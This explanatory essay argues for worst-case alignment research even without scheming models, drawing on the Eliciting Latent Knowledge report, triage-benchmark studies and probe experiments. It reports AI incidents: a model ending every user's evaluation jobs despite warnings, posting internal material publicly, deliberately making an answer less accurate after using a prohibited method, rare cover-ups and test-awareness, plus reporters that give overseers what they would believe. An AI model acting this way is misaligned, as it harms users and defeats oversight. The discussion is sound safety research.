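# Reasons for worst-case AI alignment research that do not depend on scheming models

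## Typical-case evidence, worst-case methods and scheming

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Developers judge most systems by giving them many ordinary tasks and counting the failures. Worst-case alignment research is the search for training and checking methods that hold up even on the worst possible inputs or in the worst possible training runs. The best-known reason for wanting such methods is scheming, in which a model behaves well under training or testing to pursue other goals later. Estimates of how likely scheming is differ widely, and some are very low. Anyone who accepts a low estimate still has to decide whether ordinary tests are good enough.

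In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a document that describes a model's abilities and test results) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model the company had released, on essentially every dimension it could measure, and did not believe that it had any significant coherent misaligned goals. The assessment drew on tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts from targeted tests and many hundreds of hours of expert time. Yet Anthropic also thought that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Staff had seen a few dozen significant incidents while using the model inside the company, nearly all of them with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended every user's similar jobs too, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted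 internal technical material on a public web page against the user's intent.

Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish its tasks by means nobody wanted, rather than pursuing a hidden goal. Even so, the tests had not shown how bad the problem could get. Most of the trouble arose in long sessions on computers with network access, which were hard to imitate in the automated audits that Anthropic ran during training. So the company did not know how risky those earlier versions were when it first used them. It later shared the model with a limited group of outside users and urged them not to use it where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

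### What the terms mean

Typical-case evidence is results on a sample of ordinary inputs, scored by the available evaluators and summarized as an average or a rate. An evaluator is whatever judges the outputs to produce training rewards or test scores, such as a person, another model, or a program that checks whether code runs. A typical-case method trains or checks a model for good average behavior on the inputs developers expect in use. A worst-case method is meant to work for every input, or every possible outcome of training, within a stated class.

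Let f(θ, x) be how well a model with parameters θ does on input x. A typical-case method tries to make the average of f(θ, x) high, with x drawn from the expected inputs. A worst-case method tries to make the minimum of f(θ, x) high, with x ranging over the whole class. Nobody can promise good behavior on every conceivable input, but the class can be narrow. A developer might hope to show that a model never deletes a file without permission in a particular piece of software, which would be a worst-case result. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview mixed the two approaches, since it included adversarial tests and inspection of the model's internals, but its summary praised the model as "exceptionally well aligned in its average-case behavior".

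People use the word "scheming" for several things. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) reserves it for a model that understands how its developers train it and aims for high reward in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers*, distinguishes this training-time schemer from a behavioral schemer, which at some point takes substantial action to gain long-term power over its developers. Neither implies the other, because a model can game its training and never act on the plan, or go through training without any such plan and act to gain power after its goals change. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming more broadly as any covert misalignment, such as a coding agent getting around a guardrail against deleting files.

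Whether an earlier version of Mythos Preview schemed depends on how broadly scheming is defined. The model once obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate. This covert misbehavior would probably count as scheming in the broad sense. It would count in the narrow sense only if the model had also been behaving well elsewhere in order to get something later, and Anthropic did not believe that of any version it had tested. The argument about whether typical-case evidence is enough concerns the narrow, strategic sense.

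A model can also output something it in some sense knows to be wrong without hiding anything. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) gives the example of a language model that writes code. If it has often seen people make a particular bug, it will reproduce the bug even where it could have written the function correctly. Hubinger called this dishonesty and treated deceptive alignment (another name for scheming) as a special case of it. The code model has no plan, and it writes the same bug in testing and in use. A reviewer who habitually makes the same mistake will pass the code, but a program that runs it on the right inputs will catch the bug. A model that answers questions could pick up people's false beliefs in the same way.

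Hubinger also borrowed an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a large business and must choose someone to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help. Others are schemers, who want the business for their own purposes. The rest are sycophants, who want the child to be satisfied and will report false good news to achieve that, but have no further plan. Even if the child could screen out every schemer, there would still be sycophants among the candidates.

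### The argument from honest behavior

The case for relying on typical-case evidence is that a model's behavior in tests is a fair sample of its future behavior if the model is not trying to fool its testers. Engineers can find out how often a plane part breaks by testing it, since planes, as Carlsmith remarked, are not trying to deceive anyone about when they will crash. AI testing is unusual because a model might be. A model that isn't will act on any bad disposition it has picked up whenever the occasion arises, including in tests. Carlsmith's example is a model that developers trained to help with scientific research but that now follows its own curiosity even where this is harmful or dishonest. It will do so in a test if it gets the chance, even if it knows that a penalty will follow.

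Another strength of the argument is that the model only has to behave well on the inputs it will actually receive, with the options it will actually have, rather than on every conceivable input. Testers can sample those realistic cases. If there is no adversary, the large effort that a worst-case method requires seems unnecessary.

Carlsmith accepted much of this. In his view, models that are not gaming their training will plausibly be "reasonably responsive" to tests, since they are not trying to manipulate them. But people still have to choose the tests and put time and effort into running them, and it may be hard to cover enough circumstances. Anthropic makes a similar concession in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report's safety case opens with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then gives separate arguments about misalignment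 that pervades a model's behavior and misalignment that depends on context. It lists as a limitation that context-dependent forms may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

Spelled out, the step from good test results to a decision to rely on the model needs four premises:

1. The evaluator's labels are correct: what it marks as acceptable is acceptable.
2. The test inputs represent use.
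3. The sample is large enough for the failure rate that the user can tolerate.
4. No single failure is ruinous.

With correct labels, representative inputs and a large enough sample, the failure rate in testing will be close to the failure rate in use. If each failure is also tolerable, a low rate means little harm. The absence of scheming matters because scheming is one way for these conditions to fail, but it is not itself one of the conditions.

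Scheming mainly undermines the premise about inputs. A schemer that can recognize a test behaves well on it, so test inputs differ from real ones in the very feature that determines its behavior. A larger sample doesn't help if the model recognizes those tests too. Hubinger described the difficulty in training, where a schemer and a candidate who sincerely wants to help look identical from their behavior alone. A schemer might also corrupt the labels by writing code with a hidden vulnerability or alignment research designed to fail in a way useful to it. It would also choose when to fail, so the harm from mistakes in testing would be a poor guide to the harm from a failure in use.

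### How the premises fail without scheming

The labels can be wrong without the model trying to make them wrong. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses in all. Nobody alleged that the tool was deceiving anyone, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It handled stroke and severe allergic reactions correctly.

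Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, then ran the 60 basic case descriptions through six other models. On the four cases that define the emergency rate, the models' advice was not urgent enough 17% of the time with the original exam-style prompt and 50% of the time when they answered in free prose. In every free-prose failure, the model advised getting care the same day. The graders (two language models) scored this as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale had no level between that and "emergency department now". A clinician also reviewed 15 disputed answers and chose an urgency level within the benchmark's accepted range in only six. Because disputed answers are harder to judge than most, this result is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole, but it does suggest that some of the measured failures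 come from the scoring.

In this instance the labels may have made the models look worse than they were. The opposite error, making models look better than they are, is the dangerous one, and training can encourage it. Carlsmith described a model that only wants high reward, with no plan for later, as producing something like software built to impress a naive, non-technical supervisor, even if the software has other bugs. An evaluator has a blind spot when it systematically misjudges a kind of output, and a model can end up producing that kind of output by doing whatever scored well.

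The same triage research shows how test inputs can fail to represent real use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues took one asthma case and changed only the form of the answer. When the prompt forced a choice among four letters, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro picked emergency care in none of 25 runs. When it could answer in prose, it recommended emergency care in all 25. Two Claude models got the case right in both formats. Across the full set of 60 cases, however, the prose versions scored lower than the original prompts (78.7% versus 81.8%), so testers cannot correct for the format by assuming that exam-style prompts always make models look bad.

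Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in testing and those it receives in use. Anthropic's audits had this problem because they included too few long sessions on networked computers. The shift can also arise when the model notices that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cited the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model. In 43% of the automated audit transcripts, readouts of the model's internals connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behavior. A model doesn't need a long-term plan to act differently when it notices a test. Similarly, people who know that a fire drill is only a drill will walk more slowly than in a fire,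 which makes the drill a poor measure of evacuation times even though they aren't plotting anything.

The 52% figure in the triage study is 33 failures in 64 responses, which cover 16 variants of each of only four cases. On the four basic versions, the tool failed once. A sample this small may be enough to show that something is wrong when the failure rate is that high, but even a far larger sample can miss much rarer failures. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by earlier versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, testers who drew 100,000 transcripts at random from the same kind of use would have about a 90% chance of seeing no cover-up, even if the model hid nothing from them.

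Even a correct estimate of a low failure rate is not enough to show that a model is safe if one failure can be ruinous. Anthropic explained its assessment of Mythos Preview by comparing two mountain guides. The seasoned guide is more careful than the novice, but clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the added danger can more than cancel out the added care. Anthropic noted in its risk report on the model that people used it with more autonomy than any earlier one. At a rate of one failure per million sessions, ten million sessions would produce ten failures on average, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the model could access in those ten. Anthropic's own risk estimates have also changed in response to a few events. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low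 to low, citing increased uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Shlegeris's reasons for worst-case thinking

If the premises can fail in all these ways, some kind of worst-case thinking may be justified, but people mean different things by the term. Shlegeris (2021) listed several reasons for assuming that something goes as badly as it could in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, and complained that alignment researchers conflate them.

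One reason to study the worst case is that something is optimizing against you. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden traps, the AI will probably find a trap they miss, even though only a tiny share of possible plans contain one. A deceptive, scheming model is the standard example. Shlegeris added that the opponent is sometimes another AI or a person. Someone who tries thousands of prompts to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot is an adversary even if the chatbot is not deceptive.

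Another reason is that if most of the models training could find are bad, training can produce a bad one without aiming for it. This argument depends on how common bad models are, not on whether one exists. Shlegeris illustrated it by arguing that there are more routes to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment, but the same reasoning applies to a model that is merely careless or has learned the wrong rule.

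Researchers may also want a solution that is as general as possible. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although most messages have no eavesdropper, because a method that works under that assumption also works under milder ones. The comments on Shlegeris's essay include a formal version of this argument. A model's minimum performance f(θ, x) over the inputs x can never exceed its average, so a model that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average. The main objection, raised by one commenter, is that worst-case assumptions in machine learning usually make the problem impossible, so that even the best available worst-case solution is unacceptably bad. Another commenter replied that this depends on the goal. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but one can sensibly ask for low regret, which means not doing much worse than the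 best available option would have done. Generality is therefore a reason for worst-case research even if no model is deceptive, provided the goal is achievable in the worst case.

The next reason is that progress may make the most difference when success and catastrophe are about equally likely. Shlegeris supposed that the chance of success follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as alignment progress increases relative to the difficulty of the problem. The slope of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of catastrophe. This product is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, so the same progress raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50%. Researchers who think catastrophe is unlikely therefore have a reason to work on scenarios that are worse than they expect. A commenter pointed out that the conclusion also depends on how many people already work on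 each scenario and how tractable each one is. The calculation doesn't assume deception, and it applies equally if evaluators turn out to be worse than anyone thought.

Shlegeris calls the practice of preventing many unlikely failures Murphyjitsu. The example was a terrorist who infiltrates the team that labels the training data and poisons it. Shlegeris did not find this very likely, but thought there were probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be close to 10%. Some of these scenarios might involve a scheming model, but leaving them out would hardly change the total. The essay also briefly mentions Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans in general.

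Mary Phuong proposed sorting the reasons into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to concentrate on the worlds where they do. The distinction matters when deciding whether to release a particular model. A developer could accept that a method would be more general and that a bleak scenario is a good place for research effort, and still release the model, because neither point is evidence that the model is unsafe. Adversarial users, a training process that mostly produces flawed models, and a long enough list of small risks are all evidence that it is.

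## Does a model report the truth or what people would believe?

The case for typical-case evidence depends on the evaluator's labels being correct. This is most doubtful when a model has worked out something about the world that its evaluator can't see. The evaluator could ask the model, but training might produce a model that answers with what the evaluator would believe anyway, rather than with what it has worked out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out, called ELK for short. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for alignment methods that work in the worst case.

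### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many moving parts, which an AI operates because the useful combinations are too complicated for a person to plan. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

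Some plans the search finds will keep the diamond safe. Others may swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond. If the videos look the same, the plans get the same rating. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the search only ranks plans by their ratings.

The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues favored independent sensors but did not want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all and the owner would be in an arms race with the vault's own AI. A person who visits the vault and writes a report is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

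The predictor has information that the video lacks. To predict that a hacked camera will keep showing a diamond, it must represent the hacking in some form. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore considers adding a reporter, a part of the model that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in words. If the reporter answers that the diamond will be gone, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

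People can't label scenes they don't understand, so the obvious approach is to train the reporter on easy ones. In these scenes, a weak AI runs the vault, people can follow everything it does, and any tampering it attempts is blatant. The developer hopes that the reporter will also answer correctly about plans that nobody can follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

To see what this training might produce, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate how likely the values of the others are. The two nets can have different variables. For example, a person may have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's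 bag", while the predictor may have a variable for every point in space that records what is there.

One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the points that contain the diamond and reports whether they are inside the vault. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

Let z be the predictor's internal state, v(z) the video it predicts, and H(v) the answer a person would give after watching video v. The human simulator outputs H(v(z)). People produced the training labels by watching videos, so the labels are values of H(v) and the simulator fits them. The direct translator outputs what z implies about the diamond, which matches the labels whenever the people were right. If they were right about every training scene, both reporters have a loss (the penalty that training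 tries to reduce) of zero.

The translator and the simulator give different answers when a plan fools people. If the vault's AI undetectably swaps the diamond for a fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. People scoring the answers by watching the same video would mark the simulator right.

The human simulator doesn't need goals or any intent to deceive. It uses a model of human judgment to calculate its answers, and it gives the same answer to the same scene in testing and in use. So a developer who is sure that the model isn't scheming still doesn't know whether training has produced a human simulator or a truthful reporter. Christiano and colleagues also excluded motives from the questions they wanted answered, which concern plain facts such as whether the camera shows what is in the room.

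In practice people make mistakes, and systematic mistakes favor the simulator. If observers label 10,000 scenes and mistake a glass copy for the diamond in 50 of them, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone in those 50 scenes, and training penalizes it each time. The human simulator repeats the observers' mistake and gets no penalty. Measured against the labels, the translator scores 99.5% and the simulator 100%, although the translator is right about all 10,000 scenes. More labels from the same observers would leave the gap about the same and make a developer more confident in the wrong reporter. Random errors, such as occasionally pressing the wrong key, don't have this effect because nothing in the scene predicts them, so the simulator can't copy them.

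Christiano and colleagues thought developers could probably make such errors rare enough. They reasoned that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. The rate in the example above is 50 times that threshold. They suggested penalizing an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better, and training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. Developers could also find the few examples that most influence the reporter and relabel them more carefully. They set label errors aside for most of their report because, even with no errors, a reporter that says what people would believe fits the labels as well as the honest one.

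Perhaps training would favor the honest reporter anyway. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this plausible at first sight, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer. This may be what happens in many real models, and researchers have since run experiments on the question. But the training score can't settle it, because both reporters get the same score. The simulator may also be a natural result of training, since a predictor that has to forecast what people do probably contains a good model of how they think, which a reporter could reuse.

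### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues analyzed proposed solutions through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker then describes how the predictor and the people might think, and a bad reporter that the training could produce in that case. The builder can argue that the case makes no sense or that training would find the good reporter instead. If the argument fails, the builder has to propose something else.

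The breaker doesn't have to show that the case is likely, but the failure must be clear-cut. The model must understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer, and have enough information to tell that it is wrong. For example, a model might correctly predict the visible results of a theft but deny that the theft happened. Disputes about whether a chair is still the same chair after someone has replaced it piece by piece don't count.

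An obvious criticism is that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* agrees that real models will use shortcuts and a mixture of methods. It replies that a model could still reason like a Bayes net about some parts of the world, and that it would be strange for a training strategy to work on messy models but fail on a simple one. It also reports that similar counterexamples applied in the other simple cases its authors tried. But it accepts that messiness might change the size at which a method starts to fail. A method that works on Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might work on messy models of up to a trillion. So a counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how likely it is to fail on a particular model.

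### Better labels

The human simulator does well because the labels come from people who only watch the video, so the builder can try to get labels from someone who knows more. In the first proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the wrong answer, while the translator gets the right one.

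The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a better observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter's answers match the operator's labels because the operator can only use tricks a person can understand. The reporter fails when the vault's AI uses something no person knows, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look innocent.

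The builder's next idea is to add to what people know. AI assistants would do scientific research and explain the results, and the operator would use the new knowledge to plan tampering that the earlier observers could never have understood. The assistants might be untrustworthy, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes for the sake of argument that methods such as debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge, would solve this.

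The breaker replies that getting the predictor's knowledge in a form people can follow may take much more computing than training the predictor did. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Training a more powerful version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might well take less computing than training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that adds little to the cost of training the predictor, so that developers would have no economic reason to risk going without it. On that budget, the assistants may never know as much as the predictor, and the bad reporter simulates the best-informed person the budget allows.

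Imitative generalization is an attempt to avoid this drawback. It uses gradient descent to search for the change to people's own model of the world that helps them, with AI assistance, make the best predictions. A person who has adopted the change then operates the vault and labels the results. With luck, the change would add knowledge about transistors and leave ideas such as "diamond" and "robber" as they were. The breaker points out that the best predictive model might not contain those ideas. People who adopted it could predict the video very well but be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

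In *ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing this work, the Alignment Research Center described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Researchers call this problem ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and categories that a model uses to describe the world.

ELK, as Christiano and colleagues defined it, requires less than automating science. These proposals can fairly be described as attempts to automate science, since each is meant to bring people up to the predictor's level, but the problem itself doesn't require that. A reporter fails only if it gives an answer that the model has the information to recognize as worse than another. The reporter doesn't have to teach anyone physics, and if the predictor is wrong about the diamond, the reporter can repeat the mistake.

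The authors also thought that matching two models might be much quicker than discovering one of them. They imagined aliens giving people the program that simulates our universe and a way to watch it run. Discovering the program might have taken people tens of thousands of years, but finding the parts that correspond to everyday objects might take only a few years. They hoped this was true but could not yet describe how people would recognize the right match.

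### Penalties on the reporter

If better labels can't separate the two reporters, a developer can add a regularizer, which is a penalty on some feature of how a reporter computes its answers. Training minimizes L + λR, where L is the share of labels that the reporter gets wrong, R measures the penalized feature, and λ is the weight on it. With perfect labels, both reporters have L = 0, so training favors the one with the smaller R. With the 50 errors in the earlier example, the translator's L is 0.005 higher, so training favors it only if its λR is lower by more than 0.005.

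Penalizing complexity is an obvious approach, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator is more like a dictionary. However, the dictionary may grow as predictors get bigger, while the simulator stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, but their imaginary people see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and think in terms of objects that move or flicker. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells in these patterns. The simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly, so the translator is more complex if the objects are large enough.

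The example also weakens the argument that honest answers are the natural generalization. If "natural" means simple, the same training method with equally good labels might produce an honest reporter for a small predictor and a human simulator for a large one.

A penalty on computing time is more promising. The simulator must reason through the human model to answer even a simple question, while the translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. The breaker can win only if the training scenes are fairly easy for people to reason about. The simulator's running time then has a fixed limit, and looking things up in a predictor with, say, ten trillion variables may take longer than simulating a person. The builder could add scenes that need harder reasoning, but some of these, such as scenes with an encrypted message, would defeat the translator as well. "Eliciting Latent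 Knowledge" suggests that a clever choice of scenes might still give the translator enough of an advantage, but leaves the question open.

The order in which the predictor computes things may also help. The simulator needs the video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can use earlier results. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether people will see the rip. A penalty for using late ("downstream") results should therefore favor the translator.

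In the breaker's counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A bad reporter can answer "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. It therefore finishes sooner than the translator, but it is wrong whenever the robber steals the diamond.

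Another difference is that the simulator works with almost any predictor, because it reads only the video and the actions. But penalizing reporters that work with many predictors doesn't solve the problem, because a bad reporter can check a few details of the predictor, simulate a person if they match the expected values, and give nonsense answers otherwise. This check takes little computation if the predictor follows a few simple laws, even if it has a huge number of variables.

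The last of these penalties is for inconsistency across scenes. Suppose the robber succeeds unless the vault intervenes. Suppose also that people notice a certain pattern of memory use and think it harmless, but it is the first step in corrupting the camera. When the pattern is present, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People put both chances at 1%, so when the diamond looks safe, they think the two explanations are equally likely.

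Over many such scenes, the simulator reports tampering about 25% of the time and a successful defense about 25% of the time, but almost never reports both together. If the two events were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports them as independent, so penalizing the correlation favors the direct translator.

The breaker's reporter starts with the simulator's answers and changes them to remove any correlations that would look suspicious. To do this, it needs to know where human expectations are wrong. A much smaller model that is only somewhat better than people could find enough of these errors, so the reporter wouldn't need to run the full predictor many times. The authors thought this argument was far from watertight and that some other consistency check might succeed. This reporter adapts its answers to the checks, but it isn't scheming, because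 it needs no goal beyond a low training loss.

### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples the center had already listed. The center then described a new counterexample to each main family of winning proposals.

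Some entrants noted that the translator can distinguish a scene with a real diamond from an identical-looking scene without one, but the simulator can't. They suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary even when the video doesn't. A reporter that randomizes is a counterexample. It works out which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video and chooses one, using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness. If a person would be 90% sure that the diamond is safe, it answers "safe" in about 90% of such scenes and "stolen" in the rest, regardless of which scenes had a theft. It still gives the expected answers on the training scenes, where people are confident.

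A more demanding proposal rewards the reporter only if its answers are useful to another AI, for example for guessing the predictor's internal state. Randomized answers might be hard to use this way. But the reporter could encode information for the other AI in its choice of words, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

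Sam Marks proposed penalizing sudden changes in the answers. Suppose a robber hides the theft by putting a screen in front of the camera. This takes one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up entirely between two camera frames. The translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might store its conclusions as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" would then change its internal state only slightly but greatly change what that state represents, so the translator's answers can jump as well.

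Another prizewinning proposal was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each, and to penalize large changes from one reporter to the next. The center linked this to a common view among machine learning researchers that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest, because staying honest requires only small updates. Direct translation may be the simplest way to report on a simple predictor.

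If the predictor acquires a second way of modeling the world, the reporter needs an extra part to handle it. For example, a predictor that tracks individual cells in the Game of Life might begin to track whole objects too. A simulator of human belief may be simpler to add than another translator, so the reporter would probably switch between truth and human belief depending on how the predictor stores the information. Good answers on one topic would then be weak evidence about its answers on another.

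### Inspecting the model instead

A developer could also try to do without the reporter. If interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, found a neuron (a single unit in the network) that tracked whether the diamond was in the room, they could look at that neuron instead. Christiano and colleagues considered this very close to training a reporter, with the same difficulty in the hard cases. The neuron could represent "people think there is a diamond", although researchers might rule this out by looking at its connections to other neurons.

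The problem is worse when the diamond's location is a complicated function of many neurons, because researchers may have to choose between many ways to read them. If they choose the reading whose answers seem most plausible, they may build a human simulator themselves. If they can write down better rules for choosing, developers can use those rules as regularizers to train a reporter. So interpretability might solve ELK, but calling ELK an interpretability problem doesn't remove the need to choose between readings. The practical case for interpretability is that researchers can examine existing networks, which may store the relevant facts more simply than the worst case assumes.

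### Why ARC wanted a worst-case solution

Christiano and colleagues worried that a method that works for AI at human level might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. This is a particular danger for methods that depend on people being able to outsmart the AI. The worry is a reason to reject a proposal because of one imagined failure, though that may seem too strict, instead of ranking proposals by how much each one raises the chance of getting honest answers.

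They also thought that a worst-case solution, if one exists, might be easier to find than a practical one. Researchers can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and they can study problems that current models are too weak to show. Developers would learn which failures to look for even from an unsuccessful search. In Mary Phuong's terms, these are mostly reasons to focus on the worst case rather than to expect it. The example with 50 wrong labels is more immediately relevant, because a similar error could occur in any system that people train on their own judgments.

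"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a less strict approach that its authors would use if someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters, using different data and different combinations of regularizers, and would treat a plan as suspect if even one reported tampering. They would take a lone warning seriously because a human simulator would not usually report tampering that people couldn't detect. This approach uses penalties that had failed in the worst case. It depends on at least one reporter noticing the problem, and it stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms.

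Christiano and his coauthors had different views about the prospects for a worst-case solution. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that one is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The group was unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. For instance, a predictor might train a smaller model while working on a problem, and the information people need might be inside that smaller model. ARC's later work included methods for estimating the probability of very rare failures.

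Christiano and colleagues did not claim that solving ELK would rule out deceptive alignment, which could arise even if developers used a solution to reward the right outcomes. But they thought the techniques would probably apply to deceptive alignment too, because in both cases developers need a way to favor an honest model over another with the same training loss.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" was motivated by the danger from powerful AI. According to the report, every counterexample to a proposed solution can be traced back to a situation in which an AI deliberately and permanently takes power from humanity. But the two reporters in the SmartVault can differ without any such AI. If a human thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake and the predictor detects the swap, a human simulator will still answer that the diamond is safe.

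## Testing whether a reporter reads the model's knowledge

The SmartVault is imaginary, but researchers can train reporters on real models and check the answers. Ordinary accuracy is a poor check because the translator and the simulator give different answers only where people are wrong, as they are about the 50 glass copies among 10,000 scenes.

An informative experiment therefore needs questions that the labelers get wrong but the model has the information to get right. If the model doesn't know the answer, a wrong report is no evidence about which kind of reporter the training produced. The experimenter must know the true answers from another source and keep them out of training. They must also keep them out of the choice of method, because trying many methods and keeping the one that scores best is indirectly training on the true answers.

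Such questions are scarce. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. Pretrained language models are far better at this than people, and the dataset includes each author's gender. Other researchers replace the labeler with a weak model, or train a secret into a model and test whether a reporter can find it.

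### Early experiments with probes and weak supervisors

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method from 2022, trains a probe without any labels. It takes the activations for a question followed by "yes" and for the same question followed by "no". The probe turns these into probabilities p₊ and p₋ that each answer is true, and training minimizes

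(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The loss is low when the two probabilities add up to one and one of them is close to zero. A probe that outputs the truth meets these conditions, but if a character in the prompt has an opinion on every question, a probe that outputs the character's opinion has a loss of zero too. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS could in practice sort statements by whether a character agreed with them instead of by whether they were correct, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. So a reporter can report a person's beliefs even if no person labeled its training data.

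Results on "quirky" models, which researchers had trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts, were more encouraging. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes the 2023 work as showing that simple probes could recover the correct answer from the activations even when the model's output was wrong. A probe that only copied the output could not have done this. But the right answer may be unusually easy to read from the activations of a model that learned its errors in a short extra round of training.

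Also in 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, with the weak model standing in for a human supervisor. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy).

A student that copied all its teacher's labels, including the mistakes, would score 0, and one that did as well as if trained on true labels would score 1. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on data about which chat replies people prefer. The best score was 0.23. A low score alone doesn't prove imitation, since the student may make mistakes of its own. To check, one would have to count how often the student repeated the teacher's wrong answers.

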